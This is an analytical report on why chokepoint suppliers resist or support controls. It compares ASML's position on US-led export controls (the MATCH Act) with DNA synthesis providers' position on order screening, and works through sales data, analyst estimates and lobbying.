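# Why firms at supply chokepoints resist or support controls: chipmaking equipment and DNA synthesis

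## What are the two chokepoints, and what do the controls ask of the firms that hold them?

A supply-chain chokepoint is a stage of production that users cannot easily bypass. Governments like chokepoints because a rule for a few suppliers can reach thousands of users. The suppliers are usually private companies, and they have to carry out the controls at their own expense by checking orders, turning buyers away, and keeping records.

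Only a few companies, including the Dutch firm ASML, know how to build the machines used to make advanced computer chips. A larger and more competitive group of companies makes synthetic DNA to order for laboratories. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of the chipmaking machines, mainly because of concerns about China. Many governments and researchers want DNA suppliers to check each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it.

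Advocates have proposed controlling chipmaking equipment and DNA synthesis to limit catastrophic misuse of AI or biology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calling one kind of chip-printing machine "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), life scientists, technologists and former White House officials call for mandatory checks on DNA orders. ASML resists wider export controls, while several large DNA companies ask for binding rules. Comparing the two cases can test how much of that difference is due to cost.

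### The machines in a chip factory

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make one layer, a factory deposits a film of material on a silicon wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, prints a pattern on the resist with light, bakes and develops it, and etches away the material that the resist no longer covers. The factory may then bombard the wafer with ions to change its electrical properties, before it strips off the remaining resist. The cycle repeats for every layer. According to ASML's *2025 Annual Report*, the process involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

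Lithography is the printing step. The machine projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, then shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer. When it has printed one chip it shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next. The finest line it can print limits how small the transistors can be, and so how many of them fit on a chip. Engineers estimate that limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

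CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest printable feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. To print smaller features, a chipmaker needs a shorter wavelength, a larger NA or a lower k₁.

Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines print finer features by increasing the aperture. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and passes through a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water makes an aperture above 1 possible, up to 1.35 according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines instead shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nanometres. Their apertures are smaller, at 0.33 in the standard model and 0.55 in the newest, but the shorter wavelength more than compensates. If k₁ were the same for both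 types, the formula would give features about three and a half times finer on a standard EUV machine than on an immersion DUV machine, and nearly six times finer on the newest EUV model.

Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine steers it with mirrors inside a vacuum chamber. To produce the light, the machine drops beads of molten tin about 25 microns across, flattens each with one laser pulse and vaporises it with another. ASML's *Light and lasers* puts the rate at 50,000 times a second. Only ASML makes these machines. Taipei Times (2023) gave the price as $200 million each, and ASML counted 48 in its 2025 sales.

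Immersion DUV can get some of the way to the same result if a factory exposes a single layer several times, each time with a different mask, to build up a pattern finer than one exposure could print. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* lists the drawbacks as extra process steps and small misalignments that add up between exposures. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers nevertheless use repeated exposure to make advanced chips, including the Ascend processors on which Huawei runs AI, at higher cost and with more failed chips per wafer. This is why export controls on the older generation of machines matter.

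Lithography is one step in the cycle, and other equipment makers dominate the rest. Among American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research are large suppliers of deposition and etching machines, and KLA specialises in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells machines for etching, deposition, resist coating and heat treatment. ASML has two Japanese rivals in DUV lithography, Canon and Nikon, and Nikon also supplies immersion machines.

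All this equipment needs servicing after installation (repair, spare parts, software updates and support), because machines drift out of calibration and parts wear out. TrendForce doubts that third parties could fully replace the original maker on high-end tools (*U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance*, 2026). ASML says about 95 per cent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A government that wants to limit a factory's output can therefore restrict new machines, servicing, or both.

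### What may go to China

ASML may not ship any EUV machine to China. This restriction dates from 2019, when ASML had a Chinese order and needed the Dutch government to renew its export licence. American officials pressed the Dutch to stop the sale. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that the Dutch government decided against renewal shortly after a visit to the White House, and the $150 million machine was not shipped. Press reports named the buyer as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, though ASML never confirmed it. In June 2026, after a report that American officials feared an EUV machine had reached China anyway, ASML said in a statement carried by Euronext that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one.

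The controls on immersion DUV machines depend on the model and the buyer. The Netherlands tightened its rules from September 2023, after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo (DutchNews.nl, 2026). ASML needs a Dutch licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. Two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, at first needed an American licence but moved to the Dutch system in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Even with these licence requirements, ASML can still ship immersion machines to parts of the Chinese market, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026), and Dutch rules also let it service machines there. The MATCH Act, a US bill on which Congress was due to vote around mid-December according to the German market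 report *ASML Aktie* (2026), would press allies to stop both the shipments and the servicing.

American equipment makers work under tighter limits because US rules restrict both their exports to advanced Chinese factories and the support that American citizens and residents may give those factories. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 categories of equipment to any destination, not only China. The three governments' lists do not match, and TrendForce points out that a Chinese factory can sometimes buy from a country with a more lenient rule.

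### Ordering DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, so a gene's sequence can be sent as a text file. A researcher designs a sequence or copies one from a public database and sends it to a synthesis provider. The provider builds the chain chemically in the specified order, and the researcher often receives the molecule within days. Providers sell RNA, a related molecule, in much the same way, and the term "nucleic acids" covers both. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA themselves.

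Most of what customers order is harmless and useful. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* mentions medicines, vaccines, agricultural products and commodity chemicals. Worry about misuse began in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the first private efforts to prevent it to that result, which showed that someone with the published sequence of a small virus might not need a sample of it.

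Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer. The provider compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins; a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to one of these is a sequence of concern. The provider also checks who the customer is, whether they belong to a real institution, and whether they have a plausible reason for the order. The provider needs both checks. A vaccine laboratory may have good cause to order part of a dangerous virus, so a database match isn't enough to decide whether to fill an order, and a provider that checked only customers wouldn't know which orders to examine more closely. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives the example of someone who copies the published code for a smallpox protein into an order form. The provider has to decide whether to fill, delay or reject the order, and ChinaTalk considers the customer check the harder part of the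 job.

No US law requires every synthesis provider to do any of this. The federal government issued its first guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. Many large providers do screen, including the members of the industry's International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), who agree to check both orders and customers. Since 5 November 2026, a White House policy, NSTM-6, has sought to make recipients of federal life-science money buy only from certified suppliers. It does not cover a provider whose customers are all private, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close this gap. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security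 Framework*. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. China has no national screening mandate either.

### Losing a customer, or paying a little on every order

An export control stops a firm from selling to a customer, so the firm loses all the profit it made from that customer. Screening lets a firm keep nearly all its customers but adds a cost and a delay to each order.

A sales ban can cost a firm far more than a screening rule. Suppose a customer places n orders at price p, and each costs the firm c to fill, so the firm makes n(p − c) in profit. A ban on selling to that customer costs the firm the whole amount. A screening rule that adds s to the cost of each order leaves n(p − c − s), provided the customer stays and the price does not change, so the firm loses the fraction s/(p − c) of its profit on the customer. That fraction may be slight for a long gene with a good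 margin, but it could be most of the profit on a short, cheap piece of DNA, where p is barely above c.

Losing even one sale is expensive for ASML. Two of the immersion models that now need a licence cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). ASML's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and servicing its products, was 52.8 per cent in 2025. At that rate, one refused sale would mean roughly €42 million to €48 million in lost gross profit, though the margin on a particular model may well differ. ASML would also lose any later sales of spare parts and upgrades for that machine, a business that brought in a quarter of its total sales. The company sold only 327 lithography systems in 2025, and China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its total sales, so losing all its Chinese buyers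 would cost far more than complying with the controls.

The loss can be smaller than the algebra implies when the order book is full. A machine that cannot be sold in Shanghai may be sold in Taiwan instead, and demand for AI chips has kept ASML working with its suppliers to raise output. Redirecting sales is easiest for machines that many customers want. It is probably harder for older machines, since ASML attributes its 2025 sales outside EUV primarily to less advanced chip production in China. If Chinese factories stopped buying those models, it is not obvious who else would buy them.

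A DNA synthesis provider that screens its orders will lose some customers. It will turn a few away, and others may give up when it starts asking questions. Delays also matter more than they do for chipmaking equipment, because a chipmaker plans its purchases far ahead, while a biologist who expects DNA within days will notice a two-day hold. Under an export control, a government decides whether a sale may go ahead, and ASML complains in its annual report that it controls neither the licensing process nor the criteria. But a synthesis provider usually has to judge each order itself, so it needs staff who are competent to do so.

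The two cases also differ in competition. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so the control keeps them from Chinese chipmakers without handing the sales to a rival, though ASML still loses the profit. Immersion DUV is less secure, because Nikon also sells it and Chinese firms have begun to build their own. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), citing The Information, puts planned Chinese output of DUV machines at five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, well short of demand from local factories.

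Synthesis providers compete on price and speed, and a customer who dislikes one company's terms can often send the same text file to another. If a provider that screens charges more to recover s, a rival that skips the checks can undercut it and deliver sooner, which ChinaTalk says already happens to the larger firms. When the customer moves to that rival, the provider loses the whole n(p − c), as it would under a ban, and the order goes through unchecked.

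## How much do equipment makers earn in China, and what would broader controls cost them?

ASML earned about €9.5 billion in China in 2025, out of total sales of €32.7 billion. Most of its China sales came from machines that export rules still allowed it to ship, and the rest from servicing machines already there. The MATCH Act threatens both kinds of business. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets.

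Estimates of ASML's loss depend heavily on the baseline period, because China's share of its quarterly machine sales has ranged from 14 to 42 per cent since the spring of 2025.

### Three figures for the same year

Published sources give 27, 29 and 33 per cent as China's share of ASML's sales in 2025. Two of the figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 33 per cent is a share of machine sales. The 29 per cent is a share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades for installed machines. ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, gives the totals needed to reconcile them:

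- Machine sales worldwide: 74.9% of €32.67 billion = €24.47 billion
- Machine sales to China: 33% of €24.47 billion = about €8.1 billion
- All sales to China: 29.1% of €32.67 billion = about €9.5 billion
- Servicing and upgrades in China: €9.5 billion − €8.1 billion = about €1.4 billion

Machines sold to China therefore made up just under 25 per cent of ASML's total sales, and servicing added a little over 4 percentage points. Because ASML rounds the 33 per cent, the servicing figure could be between about €1.3 billion and €1.6 billion.

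Press reports often confuse China's share of ASML's machine sales with its share of total sales. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) describes the 33 per cent as a share of total sales, which would overstate ASML's Chinese revenue by more than €1 billion. CSIS gives 27 per cent of revenue for 2025, which matches neither share for the full year. CSIS may have mistaken a quarterly figure for an annual one, since Investing.com's *ASML Q2 2025 presentation* (2025) reports 27 per cent as China's share of machine sales in the second quarter.

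In 2024, China bought 41 per cent of ASML's machines by value. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* puts ASML's total Chinese sales that year at €10.2 billion out of €28.3 billion, or 36 per cent. Subtracting machine sales, as before, leaves about €1.3 billion for servicing. In 2025, machine sales to China fell by roughly €800 million, while servicing revenue held steady or grew slightly.

The table below applies China's share to the machine sales that ASML (2025) and ASML (2026) reported, so the amounts in euros are approximate.

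| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Machine sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| Q2 2025 | 27% | €1.5 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | €2.3 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 36% | €2.7 billion |
| 2025, full year | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | €1.2 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 14% | €0.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 23% | €1.9 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales in a single quarter can be misleading, because a few dozen immersion machines can move it by many percentage points. The share fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 even though ASML sold more in China, because its sales elsewhere grew faster.

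### Why sales rose while controls tightened

Chinese purchases rose sharply in 2023, the year the Netherlands began requiring licences for newer immersion machines. An AI-generated timeline that Caixin Global published with its article puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 per cent in the third. Heise's *Lithography systems* also dates the start of the increase to just before the restrictions tightened.

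Part of the explanation is ASML's backlog of orders accepted but not yet delivered. Chipmakers order far ahead, so a year's sales partly reflect earlier decisions. In October 2024 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said that China made up around 20 per cent of the backlog, according to People's Daily Online's *ASML’s market share in China ‘may further shrink’ amid US tech crackdown* (2024). China's share of sales that year was far higher, so ASML was evidently filling its Chinese orders faster than its orders from elsewhere. Dassen expected China's share of revenue to fall to about 20 per cent in 2025.

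That forecast was much too low. Caixin Global notes that ASML had raised it to around 25 per cent by July 2025, and China ended up accounting for 29 per cent of total sales that year. Dassen said in the annual report that the DUV business in China had been stronger than ASML expected. The old backlog probably does not explain all of the difference, because ASML knew what was in it when it made the forecast.

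Stockpiling probably explains some of the rest. A Chinese factory that will need a machine next year may worry that a ban will come first. It gains by buying a year early if the probability of a ban, multiplied by the machine's value to the factory, is greater than the cost of financing and storing the machine for that year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an €80 million machine costs €4 million a year to finance. A production line that cannot run without the machine may be worth many times that, so even a modest chance of a ban can justify an early order. Governments that debate a control for months before imposing it give buyers time to stockpile.

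Dassen dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*, and he has since attributed Chinese demand to new factories making mainstream logic and memory chips. He would know what customers tell ASML about their plans, but he also has reason to present the sales as lasting. Sales figures alone can't show whether there was stockpiling. If customers had bought early, ASML's Chinese sales should have slumped afterwards, and they did in the first half of 2026. Sales then more than doubled in the third quarter, which could mean that the new factories needed more machines, or that customers were stockpiling again, since members of Congress had introduced the MATCH Act in April.

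In October 2025 the US House China committee accused ASML and other toolmakers of strengthening China's chip industry and supporting its military, and called for tighter controls on sales, The Edge Singapore reported. According to Caixin Global's timeline, the committee pointed to ASML's strong Chinese sales and argued that equipment makers had benefited despite the controls. A week later ASML announced that China had bought 42 per cent of its machines in the third quarter, more than any other market.

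ASML's accounts support the committee on the scale of the trade. The company sold about €17 billion worth of machines to China in 2024 and 2025 combined, none of them EUV. IO+ puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, and says that over 300 of these machines are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. The committee objected to how much the rules still allowed. High sales don't show that ASML broke those rules, since it could still lawfully sell some of its machines in China.

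### Less from China, more from everywhere else

In October 2025 ASML warned that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026, after two very strong years. China's share of its machine sales then fell from 36 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin Global's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) attributed the fall largely to American export controls. Controls may have contributed, but ASML had already forecast a decline from an unusually high level, and the rebound later in the year is hard to explain if tighter controls were the main cause.

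ASML's total sales kept growing as its sales to China fell. According to its *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026), sales to China in the first half of 2026, including servicing, were €2.88 billion, down 22 per cent from €3.71 billion a year earlier. China's share of total sales fell from 24 per cent to 16 per cent. Sales to the rest of the world rose by €3.5 billion, about four times the amount lost in China. Sales to South Korea alone rose by €2.7 billion.

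AI drove most of this growth. AI systems need advanced processors and large amounts of fast memory, and the makers of both were adding factory capacity. ASML's machine sales to memory manufacturers rose from €4.2 billion to €6.4 billion in the half-year. In a July interview, ASML (2026) said it expected revenue from memory customers to rise by 75 per cent over the full year.

The new business was largely in different products. EUV sales rose by €2.0 billion in the half-year, while sales of immersion machines fell by €1.0 billion. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had predicted in an interview the previous autumn that EUV would grow while weaker demand in China reduced the DUV business (ASML, 2025). Chinese customers cannot buy EUV machines, so ASML would probably have made most of the extra EUV sales whether or not China bought fewer immersion machines. This matters for estimating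 what a ban would cost, because growth in EUV kept the company's total rising without replacing the Chinese orders.

ASML's machine sales in China were also recovering by the autumn, rising 109 per cent from the second quarter to the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts China's share of machine sales at 23 per cent, behind Taiwan and South Korea.

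ASML has said all year that China will account for about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales, but its forecast for total sales has risen. In January it expected a total of €34 billion to €39 billion, which put sales to China at €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion. It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion, which puts them at €8.8 billion to €9.0 billion. The "significant" decline in China sales that ASML forecast in October 2025 would then be only 5 to 7 per cent.

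It is unclear whether the forecast share refers to ASML's total sales or only its machine sales. Dassen spoke of total net sales in July, but *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports his October forecast as 20 per cent of machine sales. If the share covers only machines, adding servicing revenue would bring the Chinese total closer to €8 billion. Either way, ASML would be earning a great deal from China in a year when the country's share of its sales had supposedly returned to normal.

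### What analysts think a ban would cost

The smallest figure covers only servicing, which IO+ says people usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, close to the €1.4 billion calculated above for 2025. Its upper figure of $9 billion is ASML's total sales in China. Losing all of that would mean losing sales of older dry lithography machines as well, along with inspection equipment and the servicing of everything ASML has installed there.

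Bank of America's estimate falls between the two. The bank concluded that a full ban on selling and servicing immersion machines in China could reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent. These figures come from AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, which summarises an Investing.com article about the bank's analysis. The bank did not subtract what ASML might earn by selling the same machines to other customers. AllMind adds that strong demand outside China could offset part of the loss.

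The 14 to 15 per cent loss the bank estimates would equal €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion of ASML's 2025 sales, about half of its sales in China that year. This is plausible for a ban that exempts dry lithography. But in a year when China accounts for only 20 per cent of total sales, the same percentage loss would be nearly three-quarters of ASML's sales there. The bank's percentages may therefore be too high for a more normal year, if early buying inflated Chinese sales in 2025.

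Bank of America's profit estimate looks rather mild by comparison. If ASML lost 14 to 15 per cent of its sales at its 2025 gross margin of 52.8 per cent and did not cut spending on research or administration, its operating profit would fall by 21 to 23 per cent. The bank's lower figure implies that ASML would cut some of those costs, or that its Chinese sales are less profitable than average. Cutting research would itself hurt a company that depends on staying ahead technically.

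JPMorgan published a lower estimate in late November 2026. In its worst case, ASML's 2028 revenue would be about 10 per cent below the bank's forecast and earnings per share about 12 per cent below, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Holding Aktie als Euro Stoxx 50 Verlierer am Mittag* (2026). The bank assumed that ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing lithography machines in China and about a third of the demand for equipment there. Reports differ on which equipment it meant. Nieuws.nl's *Analisten*, carrying a report from the ANP and Bloomberg news agencies, refers to advanced equipment, while the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* refers to ASML's less advanced tools. Both descriptions could fit immersion DUV, which is advanced by Chinese standards but a generation behind EUV.

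These assumptions add up to 10 per cent only if China is a large part of ASML's business. In 2025, a third of Chinese machine sales plus half of Chinese servicing came to a little over 10 per cent of ASML's total sales. If China made up 20 per cent of those sales, the same losses would be 7 or 8 per cent. JPMorgan may expect Chinese demand to be higher in 2028, or the press accounts may leave out part of the calculation.

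JPMorgan's 10 per cent may not allow for machines resold elsewhere, as none of the press accounts mentions them. Despite this estimate, the bank kept its recommendation to buy the shares and set a target price of €2,100, about 75 per cent above the market price, according to *Al Bayan*.

The final law may also be narrower than the bans that analysts have modelled. The version introduced in April covered every immersion machine, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower one after industry objected, The Vanguard USA reports. The more the bill lets officials decide which equipment counts, the harder it is to predict how much equipment makers would lose.

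### How much could ASML sell elsewhere?

These estimates could change a great deal depending on how many of the banned machines ASML could sell to other customers. In the first half of 2026, ASML sold 40 immersion machines for €3.33 billion, or about €83 million each. If a ban stopped it from selling 40 such machines a year to China, it would lose €3.3 billion in annual revenue before any replacement sales. The net loss would be about €0.8 billion if other customers bought 30 of those machines at the same price, and €2.5 billion if they bought only 10.

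In late 2026, ASML was unusually well placed to sell machines meant for China to other customers instead. It expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, and some customers are already asking about orders for 2030. A ban that took effect during the shortage might therefore cost ASML much less than the gross estimates.

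The shortage may not last, partly because ASML is working to end it. The company can build about 130 immersion machines in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30 per cent in 2027 and is looking into a further 30 per cent in 2028, which would bring capacity to around 220. Dassen expects Chinese demand to remain very strong in 2027 and beyond. If ASML expands expecting Chinese orders and a ban takes effect once the new capacity is ready, it could be left with more machines than other customers want. This makes JPMorgan's choice of 2028 as the test year useful.

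How easily ASML could resell its older models depends on demand from makers of mainstream chips outside China. That demand was weak in 2025, when ASML's DUV sales outside China were slightly below its expectations. Demand has since improved, and ASML said in July that it would ship considerably more dry DUV machines in 2026.

ASML would find it harder to replace its servicing revenue, because it comes from machines already installed in China. Its engineers could move to other sites, and other customers might use the scarce spare parts, but ASML would lose the contracts and upgrades for those machines. By the same calculation as before, servicing in China brought in roughly €770 million in the first half of 2026, even though machine sales there had slumped.

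Servicing has also become more profitable. In the first half of 2026, ASML earned a gross margin of 60 per cent on servicing and upgrades and 47 per cent on machines, under the European accounting rules used in its interim report. A year earlier, both margins were 53 per cent. Many upgrades now consist mainly of software, which costs little to supply once ASML has written it. Margins in China may differ from the company-wide figures, but a ban on servicing there could reduce ASML's profits by a larger percentage than its revenue.

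Sales to China might also shrink without a ban. Since December 2025, China has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS, with one-year waivers for foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would eventually use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out. If he is right, a ban would cost ASML only the sales it could have made before being pushed out. Those sales could continue for many years, because CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography makers meet about 1 per cent of the country's needs.

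## What have ASML and the Dutch government argued against broader controls?

ASML and the Dutch government both oppose the MATCH Act. ASML has lobbied in Washington and said little in public beyond warning that a ban would help its Chinese competitors. The Dutch government declined to comment in April, but by late November its foreign minister was openly trying to stop the bill. Both have money at stake, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't make those arguments wrong. One test is whether each argument would still hold if ASML had no sales in China to lose.

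### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. According to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the bill's supporters want to close the gap between American limits on chipmaking equipment and the looser limits of allied countries.

As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give US officials 60 days to list the machines and Chinese factories that need controls. Officials would also immediately start talks with allied countries that make such machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. If an ally had not matched the American limits after 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's machines.

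The bill would ban certain equipment, including every immersion DUV machine, from all of China except existing foreign-owned factories. It would also cut off the factories of particular Chinese chipmakers from a much wider range of equipment and from servicing for the equipment they already have. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists these chipmakers as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

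The United States already restricts several of these companies, but Commerce Department officials decide case by case which subsidiaries to include and may still approve licences. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* points out that naming the companies in law would remove that discretion. A subsidiary that SMIC set up next year would then be covered automatically.

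American jurisdiction over a machine built in the Netherlands depends on what is inside it. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims authority over some foreign goods because their makers used American technology. The bill would extend this authority to any foreign machine that has more than zero per cent controlled American content, or that contains chips presumed to come from American designs, software or tools. A modern lithography machine contains many chips, so ASML probably could not build one that fell outside this definition. US officials could also act less directly by forbidding the use of essential American components in machines bound for China.

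On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee amended it further and approved it 36 to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Senate text is closer to the original. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) and *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (Amuse on X), an opinion piece by an opponent, give the same deadlines for the Senate text.

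| | House bill as introduced | House committee substitute | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US limits | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days | up to 90 days |
| How it identifies lithography machines | all immersion DUV, by name | by number on the US control list | all immersion DUV, by name |
| Servicing at the listed factories | licences refused | licence required, with a presumption of denial | licences refused |

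The texts differ less on servicing than on deadlines. The Senate text would require officials to refuse licences to service machines at the listed factories. The House committee's text would require a licence for servicing, and officials would have to certify each year that they review applications under a presumption of denial, the same standard they apply to exports. That presumption allows some exceptions, so an administration could still let ASML repair particular machines in China.

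In both House versions, an ally could avoid the American controls by adopting its own with "the same practical effect". If the ally later weakened them, for instance by granting licences too freely, US officials would have 60 days to restore the American controls. The law would expire after five years.

By July the sponsors of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the attempt (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act gained support in November, which *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes to reports unrelated to lithography. These linked Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 12 November the chairmen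 of three House committees called for the act to be included in the defence bill, and on 25 November the office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told The Epoch Times that it expected this to happen.

Congress had not decided on the MATCH Act by 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, as putting the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass as high as 65 per cent. That estimate comes from a campaigner and covers the pending measures as a group, not the MATCH Act alone. The bill's content may also change. Amuse on X mentions reports that the White House had asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

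### What ASML has done and said

ASML declined to comment the day after the bill appeared, according to Techzine's *Nieuwe Amerikaanse wet moet ASML-verkoop aan China stoppen*. It was already lobbying or began soon afterwards. ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 17 April, lists the MATCH Act under trade, manufacturing and science. It names four lobbyists, including a former senior House staff member. They approached both chambers of Congress and several federal bodies, including the Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and Treasury departments.

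American firms normally file these lobbying reports within about three weeks of the end of a quarter. A report signed in mid-April would cover January to March, before the bill was introduced, which suggests that ASML knew the bill was coming. Companies don't have to state what they asked for, so the report shows only that ASML paid people to discuss the bill with officials. Given what the company has said since, those people probably weren't supporting it.

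ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, made the company's main public argument in October, when he said that restricting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. IO+ also reported that he warned a servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. Those percentages match Bank of America's estimate for a ban on both sales and servicing of immersion machines. They are far too high for servicing alone, which brought in a little over 4 per cent of ASML's total sales from China in 2025. Dassen may have been citing the bank, or IO+ may have mixed the two up.

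Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has sounded less worried about Chinese competitors. Asianet Newsable reported this year that he considered the risk from them "pretty low". He and Dassen could both be right if Chinese competitors are weak because their potential customers can still buy from ASML. But an investor who heard only Fouquet and a member of Congress who heard only Dassen might get quite different impressions of how close those competitors are to catching up.

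### The Dutch government's campaign

Like ASML, the Dutch government at first did not comment. In April its foreign ministry said that it wasn't for the Netherlands to comment on other countries' draft laws, Techzine reported. By June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to raise Dutch concerns about the proposed US legislation. He met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, and he called it "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress directly, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*. The Dutch planned further meetings, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten has also raised the matter in Washington.

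In November the Dutch government publicly rejected the US MATCH Act. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond a country's own borders were "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) calls this a formal rejection and says the government prefers to judge exports case by case. A week later, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing.

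The Netherlands then raised the dispute with other EU countries. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in showing the allies divided, but it was relaying a POLITICO report, and other outlets also describe broad support. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The ministers raised their objections with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. He agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*.

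Sjoerdsma also began to prepare for the act to pass. TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* reports that after the meeting he said the Netherlands and the EU did not want the act implemented, and that the administration could choose not to implement it. Amuse on X puts his position more bluntly, saying the Dutch will ask the administration not to enforce the act if it passes.

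How much the administration could do for ASML and the Dutch government depends on which text becomes law. The House committee's version orders the Commerce Secretary to act unless officials certify that every allied supplier has matched the American limits, and it forbids using the extension to accept weaker rules. The Senate version covers more and moves faster, but it also requires officials to find that diplomatic options have run out and that further delay would seriously harm national security. An administration that wanted to spare ASML could decline to make that finding, so the Senate version may give the Dutch a better chance of avoiding the controls, even though it looks harsher.

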